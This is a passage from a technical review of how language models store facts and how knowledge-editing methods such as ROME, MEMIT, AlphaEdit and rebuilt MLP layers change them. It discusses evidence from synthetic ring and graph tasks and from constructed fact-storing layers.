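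Suppose we want to separate country from all other attributes for a fixed list of cities. We give each city a code made of a number for its country and a number unique to the city, which stands for its other attributes. The featurizer maps Paris's vector to (France, Paris) and Tokyo's to (Japan, Tokyo). Changing Paris's country to Japan gives (Japan, Paris), a code that belongs to no real city, so we can choose which vector it stands for. We search for any vector that makes the model answer "Japan" when asked about the country but "French" and "Europe" when asked about the language and continent, and assign that vector to the code.

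After we do this for every combination, both Cause and Iso are 100% for the cities on the list. As long as all the vectors are different, the table is one-to-one, and we can extend it to an invertible function on the whole space. The only real requirement is that suitable vectors exist, and a search will probably find many of them because it can adjust thousands of numbers at the city's position. The perfect score would then show that later layers can produce the mixed answers, but not that the model keeps country and language apart when it processes a real city.

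The same construction can confirm an account of the model that we made up. For example, we can number France 0, Japan 1 and Egypt 2, and claim that the model stores two numbers for each city and adds them to get the country, starting again from 0 after 2. Paris gets 1 and 2, which add up to 3 and so give 0, or France. Tokyo gets 0 and 1, which give Japan. If we replace Paris's first number with Tokyo's, the account predicts 0 + 2 = 2, so the model should place Paris in Egypt. We can make this prediction come true by assigning the code (0, 2) to a vector that makes the model answer "Egypt". An unrestricted non-linear map can fit almost any algorithm to a network in this way, as long as the algorithm gives the right answers without a swap and there are vectors that produce the answers it predicts after a swap.

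Probes have a similar problem. Huang and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily powerful probe only measures whether the information is present in any form. A vector that identified the city as Paris would pass this test, because the probe could itself map Paris to France.

Restricting the featurizer to linear maps reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Llama 2, linear probes identified every city attribute almost perfectly for familiar cities in new contexts, but for unseen cities they identified the language only 60% of the time and the country only 78%. The gap was largest for verbs, where a probe identified the past tense almost every time for familiar verbs but almost never for unseen ones. With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred entities, even a linear method can learn a separate answer for each entity. Unseen entities are therefore the better test in RAVEL, and MDAS scored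 60.1 on them, compared with 65.6 on familiar ones.

Testing on unseen cities rules out the simple table, which has no useful entries for them. A large non-linear featurizer might still pass by learning from the training cities how to recognise a country and how to build a vector for any combination. The separation would then come from the featurizer's own computation, so "separable" has a clear meaning only relative to a class of featurizers chosen in advance, such as rotations or invertible linear maps with a limited number of swapped dimensions.

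Such a test would be more demanding if it used cities that don't follow the usual pairing of country and language. Suppose a researcher finds separate subspaces for country and language without using any Swiss city. Swapping Geneva's country into Tokyo's vector should then make the model place Tokyo in Switzerland but keep its language as Japanese. Swapping in Geneva's language instead should change the language to French but keep the country as Japan. A subspace that could only change "France" and "French" together would fail this test, as would a lookup table built from the training cities, because it would have no entry for Geneva.

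## Facts arranged on rings and paths

When a tool fails to separate two facts in a pretrained model, the model may really have linked them, but nobody has a complete list of its facts to check. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a small world and training a model on it from scratch, because they then know every fact and how the facts are related. Two such studies give the strongest evidence for the structure explanation. In both, the models learned something like a map, with related entities close together. In one, the researchers also edited the models, and the edits damaged far more of the map than necessary.

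### Three rings of 2,048 entities

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) invented 2,048 entities with numbers for names and arranged them in a ring in random order. They then arranged the same entities in two more rings, each in a new random order. On each ring, eight relations link an entity to those one to four steps away in either direction. The 24 relations give 49,152 facts, such as that entity 567 is one step clockwise from entity 1154 on the first ring.

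They trained a two-layer transformer with a residual stream of only 24 dimensions on random walks through this world. The training data omitted some facts that were implied by their mirror images. For example, if 567 is one step clockwise from 1154, then 1154 must be one step anticlockwise from 567.

The trained model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen, depending on the ring, and did equally well on the mirror images left out of training. It also answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in a way it had not seen. A list of the training facts would not contain these answers.

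To see how the model represented the entities, the researchers fixed one relation and collected the vector that the second attention layer produced for each entity. They plotted these vectors with Isomap, which tries to preserve distances along a curved surface. The points formed a ring in the right order, and vectors for the three rings formed separate clusters.

Storing positions on a ring takes much less space than storing each fact separately. If the 49,152 facts were arbitrary, each would need 11 bits to pick one of 2,048 answers, and all of them together would take about 540,000 bits. Three orderings of the 2,048 entities take only about 59,000 bits. In a model this narrow, lack of space may be one reason the rings form.

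### One edit damages all three rings

Suppose part of a ring runs A, B, C, D clockwise, and an edit makes C, instead of B, the clockwise neighbour of A. Swapping B and C would satisfy the edit. The swap changes the eight facts about B, the eight facts about C and the 14 facts in which another entity has B or C as its answer. These 30 facts are less than 0.2% of the 16,384 facts on the ring. The other two rings don't change.

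Nishi and colleagues made such edits with ROME. They defined the distance of an edit as the number of steps between the old and new answers, so replacing B with C has a distance of 1. For each distance, they made 25 edits and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on facts it had seen in training. During editing, they used facts from a second ring to limit side effects and kept the third ring only for testing.

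| Distance of edit | Loss on edited ring | Loss on protected ring | Loss on test ring | Distortion, test ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 75.4 | 77.9 | 28.7 |

The last column measures how far the edit changed the distances between entities:

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖.

D is a table of the distances between every pair of entity vectors before the edit, D′ is the same table after it, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering.

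R alone doesn't show that a ring has broken. If an edit tripled every distance, R would be 2, but the ring would keep its shape. This may be why edits with a distance of 1 gave an R of 1.8 but lowered accuracy by less than two points. The drawings are better evidence that the shape changes, because they show the ring flattening and its points clustering after edits with larger distances.

Nearly all of this damage was unnecessary, because a consistent change would have affected only 30 facts on one ring. The losses on the test ring show this most clearly, since no fact on that ring depends on the edited one. Edits that corrected the model's mistakes also did harm. After such a correction with ROME, the model lost about 22 points of accuracy on each ring, although the corrected fact fitted the map better than the mistake had. Across these corrections, R explained about 90% of the variation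 in lost accuracy.

### Why larger moves do more damage

Nishi and colleagues argue that moving an entity further across the ring requires more distortion. The formula for ROME's side effects, which gives every other fact a share of the edit's correction, suggests how this could happen. If neighbouring entities have similar vectors, changing B to C requires only a short correction, while changing B to an entity four steps away requires a longer one. Distance on the ring would then determine the length of the correction, and the overlap between keys would determine how much of it each other fact receives.

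The keys probably overlap a lot in this model. If its MLP layers were the usual four times as wide as the residual stream, they would have only 96 dimensions. A typical fact would then receive about 1/√96, or 10%, of every correction, compared with 1% in a layer with 10,000 dimensions.

Crowding could therefore explain why the damage reached the unrelated rings. Nishi and colleagues also refer to superposition in their conclusion, attributing the fragility of edited models to the compressed and entangled storage of facts. Training wider models on the same rings would help separate the effects of crowding from those of structure. If the damage to unrelated rings disappeared in wider models while the facts on the edited ring still changed together, crowding would explain the damage and structure would explain the linked changes.

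The editing method also affects the loss on the test ring. The next table shows this loss for four editors, including PMET, another method that edits MLP layers.

| Editor | Correcting a mistake | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
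| PMET | 2.0 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

For corrections, PMET caused about a tenth of the damage that ROME did in the same model, which supports the explanation that the damage comes from the editing method. But for false facts with a distance of 2 or more, even PMET lowered the model's score by over 40 points.

Results from the other editors also weaken the claim that distortion grows steadily with distance. With MEMIT, R on the test ring rose from 1.9 at a distance of 1 to 7.5 at a distance of 2, then stayed between 7 and 9. With AlphaEdit and PMET, R also rose little after a distance of 2. Accuracy kept falling, so R doesn't measure all of the damage.

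### Months and cities in pretrained models

Language models also arrange some real concepts in rings. Nishi and colleagues show this for the months and the days of the week in Llama 3.1 405B. They tested edits on the months in two smaller and older models, Llama 3 8B and the attention-free Mamba 2.8B.

One of their prompts was "January is followed eight months later by the month of". The right answer is September, and they used MEMIT to change the models' answer to August, July or June, which are one, two and three months away. They made 36 such edits for each distance, covering all 12 months and the numbers eight, nine and ten. As the distance increased from one month to three, the ring of months became more distorted in both models. Llama's score on a revised version of the MMLU benchmark also fell gradually. They did not run this benchmark on Mamba, which had not been trained to follow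 instructions.

These edits did not logically require the months to move. Each set shortened every interval by the same amount, so the model could have adopted the edits by treating "eight months later" as "seven months later" without changing the calendar. So the distortion of the ring doesn't show that the model worked out the consequences of the edits. The lower benchmark score is also a side effect, since most knowledge questions have nothing to do with the order of the months.

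The evidence for cities and countries is weaker, and Nishi and colleagues describe it as preliminary. They used ROME to change the country that GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, associates with each of 25 large European cities. For each city, they compared an edit to the country closest to the original in the model's representation with an edit to the country furthest away. For Paris, for instance, Spain was closer than the United Kingdom. The edit to the furthest country produced about 15% more distortion on average, but the drawings showed no clear tree of cities and countries.

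### A lookup table and a map

A shortage of space might explain the rings in a model with 24 dimensions, but Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) also found maps in networks with plenty of room. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, they trained networks to memorise graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. Each edge acts as a fact, such as that B is next to A.

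A network can store these facts in an associative memory or in a geometric one. An associative memory is a lookup table, like the linear memory with three facts. Each node has an arbitrary key Φ, and a separate matrix W records which nodes are neighbours:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v).

A geometric memory has no separate table. The node vectors themselves contain the facts:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

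In the simplest geometric memory, these scores reflect how far apart two nodes are in the whole graph, even if they never appeared together in training.

Consider a path with four nodes, A–B–C–D. In the associative memory, each node has its own key, perpendicular to the others, and W contains a 1 for each pair of neighbours. In the geometric memory, the nodes are unit-length arrows in a plane, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The table shows the scores with A.

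| Memory | B, one step away | C, two steps away | D, three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

Both memories rank B first, but only the geometric one distinguishes C from D. None of the three training edges directly encodes this difference. However, the geometric memory gives each node its highest score, 1, with itself, so a network needs some additional mechanism to avoid outputting the node it started from.

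Suppose we want A to be next to D instead of next to B. In the lookup table, we delete one edge and add another, which leaves all other scores unchanged. On the map, we can move A to 180 degrees. Its score with D becomes 0.71, and its score with B falls to −0.71. B, C and D stay where they are, but A is now three steps from B instead of one.

A different change forces the neighbours to move. Suppose A should be next to D and also remain next to B, which turns the path into a ring. The lookup table only needs one new edge. On the map, A must have a score of 0.71 with both B and D. But the arrows for B and D add up to √2 times the arrow for C, so

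A · C = (A · B + A · D)/√2 = (0.71 + 0.71)/1.41 = 1.

A would then score higher with C, which should be two steps away, than with either of its neighbours. Adding dimensions doesn't help, since the equation holds wherever we place A. We have to move at least one of the other nodes. The structure explanation predicts this kind of entanglement, which doesn't depend on a shortage of space.

### Finding a path without seeing it

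The main evidence that networks use such maps comes from the path-star task, which uses a graph with thousands of separate arms extending from a central root node. Given the last node of an arm, the network must produce the path from the root to that node.

Only the first step is difficult, because the network has to choose among thousands of arms at the root, while each later node has only one possible successor. With a lookup table, the network would have to trace the arm back from its end, one edge at a time, before producing its first answer. With a map that puts each arm in its own region, it could choose the neighbour of the root that is closest to the end node.

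Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the original version of this task, in which the prompt describes a new graph each time. Transformers trained to predict the next token fail at it even on very small graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead used a fixed graph that the network had to memorise in its weights. They tested three such graphs, with 5,000 arms of length 5, 10,000 arms of length 6 and 10,000 arms of length 10. The main network was a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch.

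During training, the network saw every edge in the graph but complete paths for only 75% of the arms. It found the paths for the remaining arms with up to 100% accuracy, depending on the graph. A random first step would be right at most 0.02% of the time. The network could also learn the first step when training scored only that step, so it didn't depend on feedback from the later steps.

The first and last nodes of an arm had more similar vectors than nodes from different arms, which may explain how the network did this. When the researchers froze the vectors at their random starting values, the network failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the training data. They treat this as preliminary evidence that a lookup table is not enough for the task.

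### Maps without an obvious cause

The path-finding examples might have caused the network to build the map, since they reward it for connecting distant nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this by training only on single edges, and the first and last nodes of each arm still ended up closer together. The researchers also trained networks on the edges of several very small graphs, including a ring of 15 nodes and a four-by-four grid, and again found maps.

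Lack of capacity doesn't explain these small maps either. One network had 512 dimensions for its 15 nodes, enough to give every node its own perpendicular direction. A network of the same design could learn every edge by adjusting its middle layer while its random node vectors stayed frozen. When the researchers let the node vectors change too, a map appeared. It also appeared without weight decay or dropout, two common ways of discouraging memorisation.

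The argument about capacity is less direct for the large graphs. It relies on the capacity limit that Nichani and colleagues proved, which would allow around 160,000 associations at a width of about 400, more than the number of edges in the graph with 10,000 arms of length 6. The limit is approximate, so the small networks are better evidence on this point.

In the small networks, training found lookup tables more easily than maps, which counts against another possible explanation, that maps are easier to find. With frozen node vectors and a high learning rate, gradient descent built a lookup table in two steps, whereas a map took about 100.

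Maps are also not always more compact than lookup tables. A lookup table for a ring of 15 nodes records one neighbour for each node, which takes about 15 × log₂15 = 59 bits. A simple map in the plane takes about 87 bits, using the estimate of Noroozizadeh and colleagues that each coordinate needs log₂(15/2) bits. If the table records the edges in both directions, it takes about 117 bits, which is more than the map. However, the small transformers also formed maps when they learned the edges in only one direction.

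The researchers looked for a cause in an even simpler network, which had only node vectors and scored each pair of nodes by the dot product of their vectors. Although the vectors had 100 dimensions, more than the number of nodes, they still settled during training into a few patterns that change gradually across the graph. For the four-node path, the most gradual useful pattern assigns the nodes 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65, which puts them in order along a line. The next pattern assigns them 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which bends the line into an arc.

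Each of these patterns is an eigenvector of a matrix calculated from the edges, and it contains information about the whole graph because it extends across all the nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain informally why training tends to produce these patterns, but this network cannot store an ordinary lookup table, so their account can't show why deeper networks tend to learn a map when they could store either. The researchers leave that question open and note that some less obvious pressure in training may still be responsible.

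Whether a network forms a map also depends on its starting values and training settings. In the networks with 15 nodes and 512 dimensions, small starting values for the node vectors led to a map. With much larger starting values and a low learning rate, the network stored the same edges as a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay made the storage more geometric.

This comparison matters for the three explanations because both networks had the same facts and the same width. Entities can have overlapping vectors even when the network has plenty of room, but relations among the facts don't force the overlap. Editing both kinds of network would directly test the structure explanation. If the same edit disturbed related facts in the geometric network but not in the lookup table, the map would be responsible for the difference.

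### When a ripple effect is correct

If a fact is a position on a map, changing it alone can contradict other facts in the model. Suppose five entities on a ring run A, B, C, D, E clockwise, and an edit makes C the clockwise neighbour of A. If nothing else changes, C is both one step and two steps clockwise from A, which is impossible on this ring.

More than one change would make the ring consistent again. Swapping B and C gives A, C, B, D, E, while swapping A and B gives B, A, C, D, E. The table compares the answers.

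| Question | Before edit | After swapping B and C | After swapping A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is one step clockwise from A? | B | C | C |
| What is two steps clockwise from A? | C | B | D |
| What is one step clockwise from C? | D | B | D |
| What is one step clockwise from D? | E | E | E |

The answer to the second question should change, but the edit doesn't determine whether it becomes B or D. The third answer may change, but the fourth and every answer about an unrelated ring should stay the same. A fair test would accept any consistent set of answers and count only other changes as damage.

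Real facts raise the same difficulty. Nishi and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Reggie Miller, instead of Michael Jordan, the NBA's most valuable player in 1998. The edit doesn't determine whether Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls, still reached the finals that year, or whether Miller played for the Bulls.

How much this affects a test depends on the size of the structure. On a ring of 2,048 entities, so few facts need to change that we can treat almost any large loss as damage. The effect is larger on a calendar, which has 132 facts of the form "March is two months after January" if we count every month and every interval from one month to eleven. Swapping two months that aren't six months apart would change 42 of these facts, almost a third. A test that expected all the other facts to stay the same would mark many consistent answers as errors.

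The same overlap between vectors could cause both a change that follows from the edit and damage to an unrelated fact. A better editing method should remove only the damage.

### From graphs to facts in language

These results may not carry over to ordinary facts. Both studies mainly used symbolic graphs, in which each entity is a single token and all relations have the same form. In text, names often span several tokens, and the same relation can be worded in many ways. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also trained only small and medium-sized networks, and caution that their findings may not hold for other types of graph. Their networks had some success on a harder graph in which the arms branch at every step, but accuracy was much lower when the test paths didn't overlap with the training paths.

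The large path-star task also required training on each edge in both directions. Networks trained only on edges leading away from the root struggled to find paths in either direction. This resembles the reversal curse, in which a language model that has learned "A is the parent of B" fails to recall that B is the child of A. Networks trained on the small graphs formed maps even without training on reverse edges, so those in the large task may have lacked either a good map or the ability to retrieve facts from it. Text often states a fact in only one direction, which could make such maps weaker in language models.

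Many facts about the world have little structure connecting them. For example, a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their occupation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that a lookup table adequately describes unconnected facts, and think the geometric account becomes necessary only when facts depend on each other. Facts about geography and family relations are therefore more likely to show this kind of entanglement than facts about which sports unrelated athletes play.

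Even a structured memory can allow one arbitrary fact to be changed without affecting others. In the main theoretical construction of *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, each subject's vector has a separate block of coordinates for each relation. If someone was born in London and works as a physicist, we could replace "London" in the birthplace block without changing the occupation. Other people's vectors wouldn't change either, including those of people born in London. The small transformers in the paper learned a less tidy version, and its experiments on pretrained language models are preliminary.

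## Replacing the whole layer that stores the facts

Researchers can build a layer from a known list of facts, then revise the list and build the layer again. In a one-layer transformer, this changed 10% of 16,384 facts almost perfectly. The best conventional editor made about half of the changes and damaged almost a quarter of the other facts. The result suggests that crowding alone doesn't prevent a method from changing some facts in a densely packed layer while keeping the answers to the rest.

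### Solving for the weights

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculate the weights of an MLP layer directly from a list of keys and values, without ordinary training. They use the gated design common in recent models:

MLP(x) = D E (σ(Gx) ⊙ Ax).

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, and σ is a nonlinear function. The gate σ(Gx) scales the output of each neuron, and D and E together act as the layer's last matrix.

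The first step is to choose an output for each value. Using the value vector itself can fail, because another value may score higher. If one value is (1, 0) and another is (2, 0), the output (1, 0) scores 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The output (−1, 0) scores −1 and −2, so the first value scores higher. For each value, Dugan and colleagues therefore calculate the output that makes its score exceed every other value's by the widest margin.

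The second step compresses these outputs. Multiplying an output u by the transpose of a random matrix D gives a shorter code, c = Dᵀu, with m numbers. Multiplying the code by D then gives a rough copy of u. Since the copy only has to rank the right value first, m can be small, growing with the logarithm of the number of values.

The third step makes the rest of the layer return the right code for each key. Each number in the code has its own group of neurons, and E adds up that group's outputs. Once G is filled with random numbers, this sum depends linearly on A, so finding A means solving a system of linear equations with one equation per fact. A group of h neurons with d inputs has h × d unknown entries in A. For almost any set of keys, a solution exists if h × d is at least the number of facts.

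In the three-fact memory, the keys for Paris, Tokyo and Cairo added up to zero, so no linear edit could change Paris alone. The gates make this possible. If a gate multiplies the three keys by 1, 2 and 3, they no longer add up to zero. Together, a neuron with this gate and a second neuron whose gate is always 1 can give each city any output.

One fact can therefore change while the readouts of all the others stay the same, even in a crowded layer. Suppose 10,000 facts have keys with 100 dimensions and codes with 40 numbers. Each group needs 100 neurons, so the layer has 4,000. ROME would edit the last matrix, where 10,000 keys share 4,000 dimensions, and no edit to that matrix can change one readout alone. But if we keep G and solve for A again with one new code, the layer returns exactly the old codes for the other 9,999 keys. This guarantee covers only the exact keys on the list, and the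 new A may respond strongly to slightly different inputs, as the long vector u did in the three-dimensional memory.

### A sum of products with better keys

In 2026, Garcia and colleagues simplified the construction. They fill A and G with random numbers and treat the neurons' outputs as a new key,

φ(x) = Ax ⊙ Gx.

The last matrix is then the usual sum of products, with one term vφ(k)ᵀ per fact. With suitable scaling, the overlap between two new keys is on average the square of the overlap between the original keys. An overlap of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, so other facts contribute less to each readout.

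Two improvements, neither of which requires gradient descent, make this layer more efficient. One is whitening, the same correction for heavily used directions that ROME makes with C⁻¹. The other replaces the random numbers in G and then in A with least-squares solutions fitted to the list of facts.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a whitened memory of this kind if the stored examples span all the directions its neurons use. But the proof takes the layer's own outputs as the stored values, so it holds whatever the layer computes and doesn't show that training arrives at the same solution as the construction.

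### Parameters per fact

When the vectors are spread out well enough, both constructions store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate. Nichani and colleagues proved a guarantee for their MLP that is weaker by a large power of log F.

Constant factors still matter in practice. The layers that Dugan and colleagues calculated needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the older construction, but about 20 times more than layers trained by gradient descent. Garcia and colleagues' best calculated layers, tested later, needed only 6 to 10 times more parameters than trained ones.

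The earlier paper also examined which property of the value vectors determines how large a layer must be. The largest overlap between any two values explained only about 10% of the variation in the size of trained layers, while a measure called decodability explained over 97%. To calculate decodability, one chooses the best possible output for each value, measures that value's lead over the others, adjusted for the lengths of the vectors, and takes the smallest lead. The test used artificial vectors, but the result is a reason not to judge how crowded a memory is from overlaps alone.

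### Facts that are stored but hard to use

A layer can store every fact it was given and still be of little use to a transformer, because attention never delivers exactly the stored key. It mixes in some information from other tokens, so the correct value must score far enough above the others that this noise doesn't change which one ranks first.

Garcia and colleagues showed this with 2,048 facts in a task where attention had to find one key among meaningless tokens. Once the layer was wide enough, it ranked the right value first for every exact key. The transformer matched that accuracy only with even wider layers, where the right value had a larger lead over the others.

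Dugan and colleagues found a trade-off between capacity and usability. They defined capacity as the share of the facts that the layer stores, and usability as the transformer's accuracy divided by that share. If a layer stores 90% of the facts and the transformer answers 81% correctly, its usability is 90%. Whitening the vectors more strongly before training the layer let it store more facts but made them harder for the transformer to use. Whitening magnifies small differences between values, and stronger whitening also made the layer more sensitive to small changes in its input.

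The layer's training objective also matters. In one test, Garcia and colleagues trained a layer only to rank the right author first. It was 100% accurate on its own but only about 90% accurate inside a transformer. When they instead trained the layer to reproduce each author's full vector, the transformer's accuracy rose to 99.8%.

### Swapping in a revised layer

Garcia and colleagues tested editing on 16,384 book-author pairs from Goodreads, with one book per author. They first trained an MLP layer to store the pairs and froze it. They then trained a one-layer transformer around it on sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell", using 16 phrasings per fact.

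The frozen layer had 512 neurons and a width of 256. Its three matrices contained about 393,000 parameters, or 24 for each of the 16,384 facts. The layer was crowded, with 32 facts per neuron. For an average edit to its last matrix, the formula for ROME's side effects gives a total squared interference of at least 16,384/512 − 1 = 31.

The researchers assigned different authors to 2%, 5% or 10% of the books, trained a new layer on the complete revised list and replaced the old layer with it. They left the rest of the transformer unchanged. For comparison, they edited the original layer with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, using each method's best-scoring settings.

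| Facts edited | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | Score | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Swap | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.02 |
| | AlphaEdit | 0.896 | 0.899 | 0.981 | 0.924 | 1.00 |
| | MEMIT | 0.643 | 0.645 | 0.990 | 0.729 | 1.00 |
| | ROME | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 1.24 |
| 10% | Swap | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.02 |
| | AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 | 1.01 |
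| | MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| | ROME | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 2.41 |

Efficacy is accuracy on the changed facts, paraphrase is accuracy on other wordings of them, and specificity is accuracy on the facts that should stay the same. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. For AlphaEdit at 10%, the score is 3/(1/0.482 + 1/0.482 + 1/0.766) = 0.550. An ordinary average would give ROME 0.56 at 10%, although ROME destroyed almost every fact it should have preserved.

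The last column compares perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on all the other words before and after editing. The swap did slightly worse here than AlphaEdit and MEMIT. Its perplexity was 1.02 times the original after 10% of the facts changed, and 1.06 times in the test with 5%.

Both conventional editors failed. ROME made most of the changes but overwrote nearly everything else, while MEMIT preserved the other facts but made almost none of the changes at 10%. Both methods started from the same layer, so crowding alone can't explain the difference. A wider search over settings might have found a better balance for MEMIT.

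Although the constructions inspired this test, the layer that scored 0.999 was trained by gradient descent. Garcia and colleagues repeated the test with a layer calculated by their best construction, which needed 1,024 neurons to store the list well. When they edited up to 10% of the facts by swapping in a recalculated layer, the score stayed above 0.98. Perplexity on other words after the swap stayed below 1.11 times the original. The best conventional editor scored 0.847 with 10% of the facts edited.

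The improvement from 0.550 to 0.847 for the best conventional editor fits the capacity explanation, since doubling the number of neurons lowers the minimum interference from 31 to 15. But the two layers also came from different procedures, so width may not be the only cause.

Both swaps are strong evidence that an editor can change selected facts in a densely packed layer if they know the whole list and can rebuild the layer. Crowding limits what a small change to one matrix can achieve, but a rebuilt layer of the same size can store the revised list.

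### A layer built to be replaced

The comparison gives the swap a large advantage. The new layer had up to 10,000 rounds of training on all 16,384 facts, while the conventional editors calculated each change from a single prompt and adjusted only the last matrix. A useful control would give an editor the complete revised list but still restrict it to that matrix. This would separate the benefit of having every fact from the benefit of rebuilding the whole layer.

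The transformer's design also helped it learn to use the frozen layer as a replaceable store. Every title and author name was a single token, and the researchers froze these tokens' vectors. They removed the residual connections around attention and the MLP layer, and fixed two of the attention matrices so that attention passed its inputs on unchanged. A small separate component handled ordinary words.

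Without such restrictions, attention may memorise some of the facts itself. In experiments with meaningless tokens, Garcia and colleagues counted how many facts a transformer could recall with the layer it had trained with, and then with a replacement layer that stored new facts. For most kinds of layer, the count was two to eight times higher with the original, which suggests that attention was helping to store the original facts. In an ordinary language model, swapping one MLP layer could leave old facts in attention and in other layers.

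Nobody has a complete list of the facts in a pretrained model, and its MLP layers do much more than recall facts. Garcia and colleagues took a step towards real models by recording 500,000 pairs of input and output vectors from a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Their calculated layers could store samples of up to 16,384 pairs with at least 98% accuracy, and the number of parameters grew at the predicted rate. The constructions can therefore handle the uneven vectors of a real model. But each pair records what the layer did at one token, not which fact it was recalling, so an editor still wouldn't know which pairs to change.

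The test also provides little evidence about the structure explanation, because the book and author pairs are independent. Giving *1984* a new author doesn't require changing any other pair on the list. If the facts were related, whoever revised the list would first have to work out every consequence.

### Training models to keep facts elsewhere

Another approach makes facts separable from the start of training. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn to retrieve specific facts from an external database, while common knowledge and language skills stay in the weights. Editing the database can then change or delete a fact without altering the shared weights.

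*Co-LMLM* (2026) develops this idea by moving factual passages into an index that doesn't require a fixed set of relations. The model learns to predict text and find the right entry at the same time. The paper contrasts this with MemSinks, a 2025 method that confines memorised material to particular parameters but keeps it inside the model.

These designs have drawbacks. A model must learn during pretraining when and how to consult the database, so the method doesn't separate the facts in existing models. Someone must also decide which parts of the training text count as facts to store in the database. At run time, the model depends on finding the right entry.

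A model trained to use a database may also store some of the same facts in its weights, so deleting a fact from the database may not make the model forget it. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) tests for this by deleting facts from the database and then determining which of the model's answers come from its weights and which from retrieval.

Even if the database contains all the facts, changing one entry doesn't update the others, so editing the entry for Paris to place it in Italy would leave the Eiffel Tower's entry unchanged.
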